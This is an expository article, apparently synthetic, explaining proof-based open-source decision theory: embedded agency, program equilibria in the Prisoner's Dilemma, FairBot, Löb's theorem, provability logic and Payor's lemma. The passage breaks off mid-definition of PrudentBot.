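# Proof-Based Open-Source Decision Theory as a Simplified Model of Embedded Agency

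## Embedded agents and programs that read source code

An embedded agent is part of the environment it reasons about and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so is any robot whose hardware is inside the world it is trying to change. Most formal theories of rational choice instead describe an agent that stands outside its environment, sends actions in and gets observations back. Proof-based open-source decision theory is a small mathematical model of the embedded case. Its agents are programs that know their own and each other's source code and act on what they can prove. The model draws on game theory and mathematical logic, and much of the work on it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit.

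### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference between the two kinds of agent with a pair of characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game would do with a given input. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

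Demski and Garrabrant call an agent like Alexei dualistic. Choice is simple for such an agent, at least in principle. It has a function f from actions to results, computes f(a) for every available action a, and takes the action with the highest value. The best-known theoretical example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

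Emmy, an embedded agent, lives inside the world she is trying to improve. The action she takes is a fact about that world, so she has no function to feed actions into. Since she takes only one action, it is not obvious what it means for her to rank that action above the others.

Demski and Garrabrant list four features of agents like Emmy:

- They have no well-defined input and output channels. The world may hold a second copy of the agent, or a reliable prediction of it, and then one decision turns up in several places.
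- They are smaller than their environment, and so cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it.
- They can reason about themselves, and improve themselves.
- They consist of the same kind of parts as the rest of the world, which means that things can go wrong inside them as well as around them.

The features overlap. For example, a world much larger than the agent can contain copies of it, and those copies leave the agent without clean input and output channels.

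The proof-based model focuses on the problem of choice. An agent that knows its own workings well enough can in principle deduce what it will do, but it must still make sense of what would happen if it did something else, even though that contradicts what it knows. The difficulty is practical as well as philosophical, since in Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem an agent takes five dollars instead of ten as a result of valid reasoning about itself.

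### A world of programs

The simplified model represents the agent, the world and any opponent as programs. The world program runs the agent as one of its steps and outputs a number for how well the agent did. Demski and Garrabrant write A() for the output of the agent and U() for the output of the universe. The code of U contains a call to A, and the code of A may refer to U. Nothing is random and no code is hidden, so the outcome is mathematically determined, and an agent can be uncertain about it only because it has not finished the calculation. To reduce that uncertainty, agents search for proofs and act on what they find.

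This keeps much of Emmy's situation. The agent can reason about itself, and it is the same kind of thing as everything around it. It also no longer affects its environment only through its output, since an opponent that reads its code can respond to how it decides as well as to the action it takes. The basic model leaves out Emmy's limited size, because its agents search through proofs of any length, which no physical system could do.

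LaVictoire, whose lecture notes *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015) cover much of this field, told a sceptical reader that researchers start with deterministic objects in formal systems because it is easier to prove theorems about them. He compared the approach to looking under the streetlight before going into the dark. He hoped that many of the phenomena would remain once researchers added randomness and limits on computation.

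There is another reason to delay adding randomness to the model. In the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), a reader proposed giving the agent a vanishingly small chance of taking each action, so that it could always consider what each one leads to. Garrabrant replied that such private random bits help only if they are guaranteed not to affect the rest of the world. That guarantee restores the separation between agent and environment that the model was meant to avoid.

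### The Prisoner's Dilemma with open source code

Most of the results concern the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, illustrates it with two programmers who must each decide whether to open some of their disk space to the public. Both do better if both open their disk space than if neither does, but each does best if only the other opens his. The payoffs used here are as follows, with the row player's first in each pair.

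| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets one point more by defecting: 3 instead of 2, or 0 instead of −1. Defecting also lowers the other player's payoff by three points. If both defect for this reason, each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would get by both cooperating. Mutual defection is still the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing his own choice alone. The game is played once, so neither player can retaliate later, and neither has a reputation to protect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) requires only that a player's four possible payoffs rank in this order, from best to worst: lone defection, mutual cooperation, mutual defection,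 lone cooperation.

In an open-source game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs C or D. If X and Y are programs, X(Y) is X's output when given Y's source code, so a match between them produces the actions X(Y) and Y(X).

In the 1980s Ken Binmore modelled players as Turing machines (the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer) that swap code numbers before play. He still thought cooperation irrational, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) note in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit its central concept to a 1988 article by Howard. Tennenholtz later formally defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning that no player gains by submitting a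 different program alone.

Tennenholtz observed that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program that Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot compares the opponent's file with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. A player who replaces CliqueBot with any other program faces an opponent that defects, and so gets at most 0. Neither player therefore wants to switch, and mutual cooperation is the outcome of a program equilibrium, though no equilibrium of the original game allows it.

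Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player can do better against a program that ignores what it reads. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any combination of payoffs that the players can reach with their strategies, including randomised ones, provided that each player gets at least what he could secure against an opponent trying to minimise his payoff, which in this game is 0. The equilibrium concept alone is therefore of little use for predicting what programs will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), who named open-source game theory in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, accordingly separate the game between programs from the game between their designers. They argue that the first needs study in its own right, because a designer who cannot predict how a single match will turn out cannot choose an equilibrium program.

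CliqueBot is easy to predict, but it is a poor cooperator. If a comment is added to one copy, the two copies defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another and neither program finishes. A program can avoid both problems by proving what its opponent does, since this requires neither matching the opponent's text nor running its code.

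### Proofs about programs

A formal system consists of a precise language, a list of axioms and some rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. A computer can check a proof mechanically. Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms specify how addition and multiplication work and allow proof by induction. In a proof by induction, we show that a property holds for 0, and that it holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, and conclude that it holds for every natural number.

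PA is a theory of whole numbers, but it can be used to predict what a program will do because arithmetic can express any computation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) notes that for every computable function, there is a formula of PA that links each input to the correct output. The claim X(Y) = C can therefore be translated into a sentence about numbers, whatever programming languages X and Y are written in. Critch and colleagues assume that their agents look for a proof of this sentence by going through all strings of symbols in alphabetical order and checking each one. This method is extremely slow, but it will find a proof if one exists and the search runs long enough.

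An agent that acts on proofs relies on PA being sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. If PA is sound, an agent that finds a proof of "my opponent cooperates with me" can cooperate without risking a payoff of −1. Soundness does not help if the agent finds no proof. The opponent may still cooperate, because some true sentences have no proof in PA.

The proofs so far are about what programs do, but if the opponent also acts on proofs, predicting it requires reasoning about what is provable. Gödel coding makes this possible by assigning a number to every formula and every proof, much as computers store text as strings of digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* describes the routine as purely mechanical. Once proofs are numbers, "the number p codes a correct PA proof of φ" is an arithmetical statement about p. The sentence "some number codes a correct PA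 proof of φ" is also arithmetical, and is usually abbreviated □φ.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes □φ from the claim that PA proves φ, since the two are easy to confuse. "PA proves φ" is a statement about PA, made from outside the system, that a proof of φ exists. □φ is a sentence in the language of PA, so it can appear as a line in a PA proof. □φ is true exactly when PA proves φ, but the distinction matters for what PA can prove about □φ.

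Barasz and colleagues give an example of the gap. The program DefectBot always defects, so PA easily proves that DefectBot(X) = D for any opponent X. Someone who trusts PA will correctly conclude that PA contains no proof of DefectBot(X) = C. But PA does not prove this statement, written ¬□[DefectBot(X) = C], which becomes provable only after one adds the axiom that PA is consistent. An agent confined to PA may therefore be unable to reach some conclusions about other proof-searching agents, even when those conclusions look trivial from outside. Löb's theorem (1955) describes how far this limitation goes.

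To check whether its opponent cooperates with it, a program needs its own source code. It can get this code by quining, the technique by which a program or sentence refers to its own code. The program cannot contain a full listing of itself, since that listing would have to contain another listing, and so on. Instead, the programmer writes out everything the program should do, leaving a blank wherever the program's own code belongs, and stores this template inside the program as data. When the program runs, it fills the blank with a quotation of the template, which produces its own source code. The lecture slides *(Indirect) Self-Reference and Quines* (2019), from IIT Kharagpur, illustrate the technique in English with a sentence from the philosopher W. V. Quine: "'yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation' yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation". The sentence never uses the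 words "this sentence", but anyone who follows its instructions ends up with the sentence itself. Such programs exist in every general-purpose programming language. The diagonal lemma is the counterpart for sentences of arithmetic, and Barasz and colleagues use "quining" loosely for both.

Barasz and colleagues also define "agent" in a slightly unusual way, as an arithmetical formula with one blank. They do this because a program that searches through proofs without limit runs forever if there is no proof to find, so it never defects. Filling the blank with the opponent's Gödel number, which serves as its source code, gives a sentence. The agent cooperates if that sentence is true and defects if it is false. Their FairBot, for instance, cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it.

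When FairBot meets another FairBot, each will cooperate only if there is a proof that the other does, and nothing in the definition seems to get the process started. Such self-reference raises the question of whether an agent whose action depends on a proof about that same action has any definite behaviour, and whether that behaviour is any good. Another question is what we can learn from a world of transparent, deterministic programs about an agent in Emmy's position. What the model leaves out also matters, because Emmy is small, uncertain and still learning, while the agents of the basic model are none of these things.

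## How provability logic handles self-reference

Suppose an agent takes an action if and only if PA proves that it does. Let p be the sentence "the agent takes the action". The agent's definition is then p ↔ □p, where ↔ means that both sides are true or both are false. FairBot's match against a copy of itself reduces to this equation, and other proof-searching agents lead to other equations with p on both sides. Such an agent has definite behaviour only if its equation has exactly one solution.

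### Why truth does not work

Without the □, an equation may have no solution or more than one. No sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬p, the form of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), because p would be true if it were false and false if it were true. Every sentence satisfies p ↔ p, the form of "this sentence is true", so the equation doesn't determine whether p is true.

When programs' actions depend directly on each other, there may be no consistent outcome or more than one. If X copies Y's action and Y does the opposite of X's, no pair of actions fits both rules. If X and Y copy each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit, and the rules don't determine which occurs. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge looked for consistent solutions to rules of this kind. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several solutions or none, so the approach does not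 give an algorithm for playing the game.

One response is to let some sentences be neither true nor false, as Saul Kripke's theory of truth does. But *Modal definability in Kripke's theory of truth* (2024) explains that one can still consistently assign any combination of "true", "false" and "neither" to infinitely many sentences, which doesn't help an agent that must either act or not act.

### The diagonal lemma

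Self-referential sentences exist in arithmetic because of the diagonal lemma. Let C(x) be any arithmetical formula with one blank, x, and write ⌜B⌝ for the Gödel number of a sentence B. The lemma guarantees a sentence B for which PA proves

B ↔ C(⌜B⌝).

In other words, B is true exactly when B itself has the property C.

The construction resembles a quine. Let D(x) be the formula "filling the blank in formula number x with the number x gives a sentence that has property C". PA can express this because filling a blank is a mechanical operation on code numbers. Let d be the Gödel number of D(x), and let B be the sentence D(d). By definition, B is true exactly when filling the blank in formula number d with d gives a sentence that has property C. That sentence is B itself, because formula number d is D(x), and filling its blank with d gives D(d).

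The lemma also explains why arithmetic contains no liar sentence. Suppose some formula True(x) held for the Gödel numbers of all true sentences and no others. Applying the lemma to ¬True(x) would give a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true, which is impossible. Arithmetic therefore has no such formula, a result known as Tarski's undefinability theorem. *Smullyan's truth and provability* (2024) derives the theorem from a fixed-point theorem in a more abstract setting.

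Arithmetic has a formula for provability, so the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, then G would be false, so PA does not prove G if it is sound. In that case ¬□G is true, and so is G. No contradiction follows, because a sentence can be true without being provable.

The sentence G comes from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence B for which PA proves B ↔ □B. Such a sentence could seemingly be either true and provable or false and unprovable without contradiction. Martin Löb showed three years later that PA proves every such sentence.

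### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem is a general result about sentences of the form □φ → φ, read "if φ is provable, then φ".

**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

If PA is sound, □φ → φ is true for every φ. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ.

The proof uses three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. PA can reproduce the mechanical check of a proof.
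- **D2.** PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, joining them gives a proof of ψ.
- **D3.** PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is D1 carried out inside PA.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb stated these conditions in place of more complicated ones that Hilbert and Bernays used in 1939. D1 applies only once PA has proved φ. It does not mean that PA proves φ → □φ, since a true sentence such as G may have no proof.

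The Open Logic Project's textbook introduces the proof of Löb's theorem with a fallacious argument that Santa Claus exists. Let X be the sentence "if X is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose that X is true. Then the conditional holds, and so does its "if" part, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if X is true, then Santa Claus exists. But that is X itself, so X is true, and Santa Claus exists.

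Löb's proof replaces "X is true" with "X is provable" and "Santa Claus exists" with φ. Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA proves each of the following lines:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), for some sentence ψ, by the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ), from line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 3 by D2.
5. □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ), by D2.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
7. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4, 5 and 6.
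8. □ψ → φ, from line 7 and the assumption □φ → φ.
9. ψ, from lines 1 and 8.
10. □ψ, from line 9 by D1.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

The Santa Claus argument goes from "'Santa Claus exists' is true" to "Santa Claus exists" without any assumption, so it would prove anything. The matching step in Löb's proof, from □φ to φ in line 8, needs the theorem's assumption. PA does not prove "if it is provable that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so Löb's theorem gives no proof that 0 = 1. An essay in Inference compares the technique behind both arguments to Jekyll and Hyde, because it leads to contradictions in some settings and deep theorems in others.

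Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. If PA proves B ↔ □B, then it proves □B → B, so by Löb's theorem it proves B. The agent defined by p ↔ □p therefore takes its action.

### The second incompleteness theorem and PA+n

Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. A system is consistent if it doesn't prove ⊥, so ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA. This sentence is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, since an implication with a false conclusion is true exactly when its "if" part is false.

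Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case φ = ⊥ of Löb's theorem. If PA proves □⊥ → ⊥, which states that PA is consistent, then PA proves ⊥ and is therefore inconsistent. A proof of consistency from within PA would not have been reassuring anyway, since, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* notes, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

PA cannot prove that it contains no proof of DefectBot(X) = C. PA refutes DefectBot(X) = C, so a proof of it would make PA inconsistent. To rule out such a proof, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Löb's theorem extends this limitation to every sentence that PA doesn't prove. This leads to the Löbian obstacle for agents that need to trust their own proof system.

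A stronger system can take the consistency of PA as an axiom. Barasz and colleagues define PA+0 as PA, and PA+(n+1) as PA+n with the extra axiom that PA+n is consistent. So PA+1 adds ¬□⊥. PA+1 would be inconsistent exactly if PA proved □⊥, so PA+2 adds ¬□□⊥. If □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row, the strongest axiom added to PA to form PA+n is ¬□ⁿ⊥, which implies the earlier ones.

### Gödel–Löb logic

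Proofs about particular agents would be laborious if each had to go back to the axioms of arithmetic. Gödel–Löb provability logic, or GL, keeps only what is needed to reason about □. Its formulas contain letters such as p and q, the ordinary logical connectives, the symbols ⊥ and ⊤ (a trivially true sentence), and □. As axioms, it has the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic and all formulas of the following two forms:

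- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

Provability logic has two inference rules. One derives B from A and A → B, and the other derives □A from A if A is a theorem. The axiom □(□A → A) → □A is Löb's theorem, written as a formula that can be used inside proofs. It makes □A → □□A derivable, so D3 is not needed as a separate axiom. Timothy Smiley first stated this axiom in 1963, in a paper about the logical basis of ethics.

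GL is arithmetically sound, which means that if GL proves a formula, PA proves every sentence we get by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences and reading □ as provability in PA. A letter can stand for "X cooperates with Y", so a short derivation in GL gives a theorem of PA about two programs. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved the converse, that GL proves a formula if PA proves every such translation of it. GL therefore captures everything PA can prove about its own provability in this limited language.

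An algorithm can decide whether GL proves a given formula, but no algorithm can do this for PA. The problem for GL is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists expect some cases to take impractically long. *A primer on provability logic* reports that a program for computing matches between agents was nevertheless fast enough to check the examples in the paper by Barasz and colleagues.

GL is this manageable partly because it has no quantifiers, which also means it cannot express rules about all possible opponents. Provability logic with quantifiers has no reasonable set of axioms, according to a 1986 theorem by Vardanyan cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia. Barasz and colleagues list as an open problem whether there is a tractable way to study agents whose rules use quantifiers.

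### Existence and uniqueness of solutions

A formula F(p) is modalized in p if every occurrence of p is inside a □. For example, ¬□p and □(p → q) are modalized in p, while ¬p and p ∧ □p are not. De Jongh and Sambin independently proved the fixed-point theorem in 1975.

By the fixed-point theorem, if F(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula H that does not contain p and for which GL proves H ↔ F(H). Any other solution is provably equivalent to H.

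Löb's theorem gives a short argument for uniqueness. Suppose PA proves both p ↔ F(p) and q ↔ F(q). If p ↔ q is provable, then replacing p with q inside a □ doesn't change whether the boxed sentence is provable. Since p occurs only inside boxes in F(p), F(p) and F(q) have the same truth value, and so do p and q. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □(p ↔ q) → (p ↔ q). By Löb's theorem, it proves p ↔ q.

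The argument fails if p also occurs outside the boxes, because we would then need to know that p and q have the same truth value before we could compare F(p) with F(q). Without modalization, an equation may have no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p, or more than one, as with p ↔ p. Modalization guarantees the unique solution that an agent's definition needs, but it isn't always necessary, since p ↔ (p ∨ ¬p) isn't modalized and is solved only by ⊤.

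Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* gives a method for finding the solution. When p occurs inside just one outermost □, we replace that whole boxed part with ⊤ to get a formula K without p, then substitute K for p in F(p). For example, the sentence ψ in Löb's proof satisfies ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Replacing □ψ with ⊤ gives ⊤ → φ, which simplifies to φ. Substituting φ for ψ in □ψ → φ then gives □φ → φ, the assumption of Löb's theorem. So ψ is provably equivalent to that assumption and can be written without self-reference.

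The theorem also covers several equations at once, which is useful when two agents' actions depend on each other. Barasz and colleagues show that the uniqueness result applies to all sentences of arithmetic that satisfy such an equation, including sentences about programs. If the actions of two programs satisfy the same modalized equation, PA proves that the actions are the same, even if the programs' source code looks very different.

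### Calculating with a chain of worlds

If p is the only letter in an equation, a table gives the solution. The rows represent "worlds", numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each world assigns truth values to sentences. The ordinary connectives work as usual within each world, and □φ holds at a world if φ holds at all lower-numbered worlds.

There are no worlds below world 0, so every sentence of the form □A holds at world 0, including □⊥. World 0 represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent and proves everything. We assume that PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove this, so we include world 0 when calculating what PA proves. At world 1, □⊥ fails because ⊥ fails at world 0. In general, □ⁿ⊥ holds at worlds 0 to n − 1 and fails from world n onward.

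A world is not below itself, so □φ can hold at a world where φ fails. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* connects this with the fact that we cannot generally infer A from □A. On the chain, Löb's theorem becomes a form of induction. If φ holds at a world whenever it holds at all lower worlds, then it holds at world 0, so it holds at world 1, and so on.

For p ↔ □p, the formula □p holds automatically at world 0, so p holds there too. Since p holds at every world below world 1, □p and p also hold at world 1.

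| World | □p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true |
| 1 | true | true |
| 2 | true | true |

The sentence p holds everywhere, so the solution is ⊤.

For Gödel's equation, p ↔ ¬□p, □p holds at world 0, so p is false there. This makes □p false at every later world, so p is true from world 1 onward.

| World | □p | p = ¬□p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | false | true |

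Gödel's sentence G and ¬□⊥ both fail at world 0 and hold at every other world. G is therefore provably equivalent to ¬□⊥, the formula for the consistency of PA.

The equation p ↔ □¬p describes an agent that acts if and only if PA proves that it does not act. At world 0, □¬p holds automatically, so p holds. From world 1 onward, □¬p is false because ¬p is false at world 0, so p is false too.

| World | □¬p | p |
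|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true |
| 1 | false | false |
| 2 | false | false |

This time p holds only at world 0, so the solution is □⊥.

The tables work because p occurs only inside boxes, so its value at each world depends only on its values at lower worlds, which we have already filled in. For p ↔ ¬p, we would need the value of p at world 0 to work out that same value.

The values in every such table eventually stop changing. Each boxed formula starts out true at world 0 and can change only once, from true to false. If none of them changes from one world to the next, all later worlds have the same values. An equation with k boxes therefore settles by world k. The equation p ↔ ¬□□p settles at world 2. Its solution is ¬□□⊥, because p is false at worlds 0 and 1 and true from then on.

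### Reading off truth and provability

The table settles on the sentence's actual truth value. Each solution is built from finitely many sentences of the form □ⁿ⊥, all of which are false if PA is sound. PA does not prove ⊥, so □⊥ is false. Because □⊥ is false, PA does not prove it either, so □□⊥ is false, and so on. The □ⁿ⊥ sentences in the solution are also false at every sufficiently high world, so the solution has its actual truth value there. Arbital's *Modal combat* uses this truth value to determine an agent's action. The agent cooperates if the solution is true and defects if it is false.

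Whether the result holds at the lower worlds determines which systems can prove it. PA+n proves a sentence S exactly when PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → S. Since ¬□ⁿ⊥ holds at exactly the worlds from n upward, PA+n proves S exactly when S holds at all of them. PA itself proves the sentences that hold at every world.

The agent with p ↔ □p acts, and PA proves that it does. The agent with p ↔ ¬□p also acts. PA+1 can prove this, but PA cannot. The agent with p ↔ □¬p doesn't act. PA cannot prove this either, since finding such a proof would make the agent act. PA+1 can prove it without making the agent act, because the agent searches only for proofs in PA.

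### Is it an infinite regress?

The rule "I act if I can prove that I act" seems as if it could never get started, as did the match between two FairBots. Levine calls the theorem that two FairBots cooperate deeply surprising. To him, asking whether there could be a proof that there could be a proof seems to give no way to start constructing one.

An agent that searches for proofs about its own action does not have to determine that action first, unlike two programs that simulate each other. It only has to check one string of symbols after another, and each check ends after finitely many steps. By Löb's theorem, one of those strings is a proof that the agent acts, so the search eventually reaches it. If the agent only searches up to a fixed length, that limit must be high enough for a bounded version of the theorem to apply.

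PA can prove □p → p from the agent's code alone, because the code makes the agent act if there is a proof that it acts. p then follows by the eleven steps of Löb's argument, without an earlier proof that the agent acts. For most sentences φ, PA has no independent way to prove □φ → φ. An agent's action can be an exception because the agent is built to make the implication true.

The axioms and rules of PA determine whether a proof of p exists, and by Löb's theorem, one does. It is therefore a mistake to object that the agent could equally well find no proof and do nothing, even though either outcome seems to satisfy p ↔ □p. With p ↔ p, no such independent fact determines whether p is true.

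The result holds even when the regress is infinite. *Fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case* considers an infinite series of sentences φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), ..., where each φ(n) is true exactly when φ(n + 1) is provable. No sentence refers back to an earlier one. Suppose PA proves that all the sentences are true. Then it proves each φ(n + 1), which makes each φ(n) true. PA can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves that if "all the sentences are true" is provable, then all the sentences are true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they are all true.

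The outcome depends on which action the agent's rule makes conditional on finding a proof. Suppose we reverse the rule, so that the agent refrains from acting if it proves that it refrains, and acts otherwise. Its equation is then ¬p ↔ □¬p, which is the earlier equation with ¬p in place of p, so PA now proves ¬p and the agent refrains. Barasz and colleagues make the same point about two FairBots, which cooperate with each other even though mutual defection also looks consistent at first, because a FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect.

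## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, has the virtue of being unexploitable. Barasz and colleagues call an agent X unexploitable if there is no agent Y such that X cooperates with Y while Y defects against X. CliqueBot meets this definition because any copy it cooperates with also cooperates. An unexploitable agent never gets −1, the payoff for cooperating while the other agent defects.

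Howard and the economist Preston McAfee each proposed CliqueBot independently before Tennenholtz used it in 2004. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that Howard wrote his version in BASIC, while McAfee's was a formula in the language of recursion theory. The two versions follow the same rule, but they would defect against each other because their code is different. A designer could add a list of other acceptable programs to CliqueBot, but two different programs would then cooperate only if their designers had anticipated each other.

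### FairBot and the Löbian circle

FairBot avoids both CliqueBot's dependence on exact copies and the endless regress of programs that simulate each other. It cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it:

FB(X) = C ↔ □[X(FB) = C].

FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound. It cooperates with X only when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and whatever a sound PA proves is true. No program can therefore get a payoff above 2 against FairBot. If two FairBots cooperate, neither player gains by switching to another program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

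When both players submit the same FairBot, the match reduces to p ↔ □p, and by Löb's theorem both cooperate. But the two actions are then the same sentence, which hides how the agreement comes about. Barasz and colleagues therefore also give a proof for two FairBots with different code. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA proves each of the following lines:

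1. □A → B and □B → A, from the code of the two programs.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), since a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Barasz and colleagues call this pattern a Löbian circle. They credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof that FairBots cooperate, which he gave in an unpublished draft. The chain of worlds gives the same result for the equations A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. Every boxed sentence holds at world 0.

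| World | A = □B | B = □A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true |
| 1 | true | true |
| 2 | true | true |

An older argument for cooperation relies on similarity. If both players are rational and in the same situation, each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion, so each should choose as if choosing for both. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. The argument is controversial, partly because it is unclear how similar two reasoners must be. The Löbian circle requires only the two implications in line 1, not general similarity between the players.

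The FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems include a common system, such as PA, that can prove the implications in the circle. For example, one FairBot could use PA+1, which has the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other could use PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent (□⊥). But a FairBot that relies on a false axiom is no longer safe. If PA is consistent, a program that cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction always defects. A FairBot with the axiom □⊥ nevertheless proves that this program cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates and gets −1.

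*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that proof-based FairBots also cooperate with a FairBot that, instead of searching for proofs, simulates its opponent and occasionally stops the simulation at random.

### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

The proof of the Löbian circle is short because it relies on Löb's theorem for most of the argument. A lemma by James Payor gives a more direct proof.

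**Payor's lemma.** If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains the lemma by letting x be "everyone in the group cooperates". He calls the group trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does cooperate. The lemma's assumption is then that the group cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy. PA proves each line:

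1. x → (□x → x), a tautology. If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2. If the group verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3. The group is trustworthy.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1. The group is verifiably trustworthy.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5. The group cooperates.

The proof of Payor's Lemma doesn't need the diagonal lemma or D3, the condition that provable sentences are provably provable, while the proof of Löb's theorem needs both. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, meaning any logic with the rules corresponding to D1 and D2. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* says the proof takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for an argument that first proves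 Löb's theorem.

The lemma also extends easily to groups. Let E be the sentence that three agents all cooperate. Each agent has its own proof system, and □ₑφ means that all three systems prove φ. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □ₑE → E. If all three systems prove this, all three agents cooperate, so □ₑ(□ₑE → E) → E. This is the assumption of Payor's lemma, so E follows. The agents also cooperate if each instead looks for a proof that the other two cooperate, but showing this takes a longer proof, which has to track what each agent can prove about the others.

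A reader of the post objected that an agent might cooperate precisely because no proof of cooperation existed. A conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so an agent that proved ¬□ₑE would also have proved □ₑE → E, and would therefore cooperate. This would be a strange and dangerous reason to cooperate, but it never arises if the agents' systems are consistent. A proof that some sentence is unprovable would also prove consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

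For two players, the corresponding rule is A ↔ □(□A → B), where A and B now mean that the agent and its opponent cooperate. The agent cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate if the agent provably cooperates. A comment under the post shows that this rule is equivalent to FairBot's, A ↔ □B. If □B holds, then so does □(□A → B), so A holds. Conversely, suppose A holds. Then □(□A → B) holds, and by D3 it is itself provable, which gives □A and then □□A. By D2, □(□A → B) and □□A give □B.

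Payor's lemma therefore gives a simpler explanation of the same behaviour in this setting, but no new behaviour. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* develops several similar rules and acknowledges that their core mechanism resembles Löb's theorem. The difference between Payor's lemma and Löb's theorem may matter more when agents are uncertain. According to *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Löbian cooperation is fragile because a small difference in the strength of the players' proof systems can determine whether they cooperate, even if both players are confident that both systems are sound. Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt to probabilities.

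### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, because PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates. FairBot gets 2 from this match, although it would get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this its main fault and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates with X if and only if

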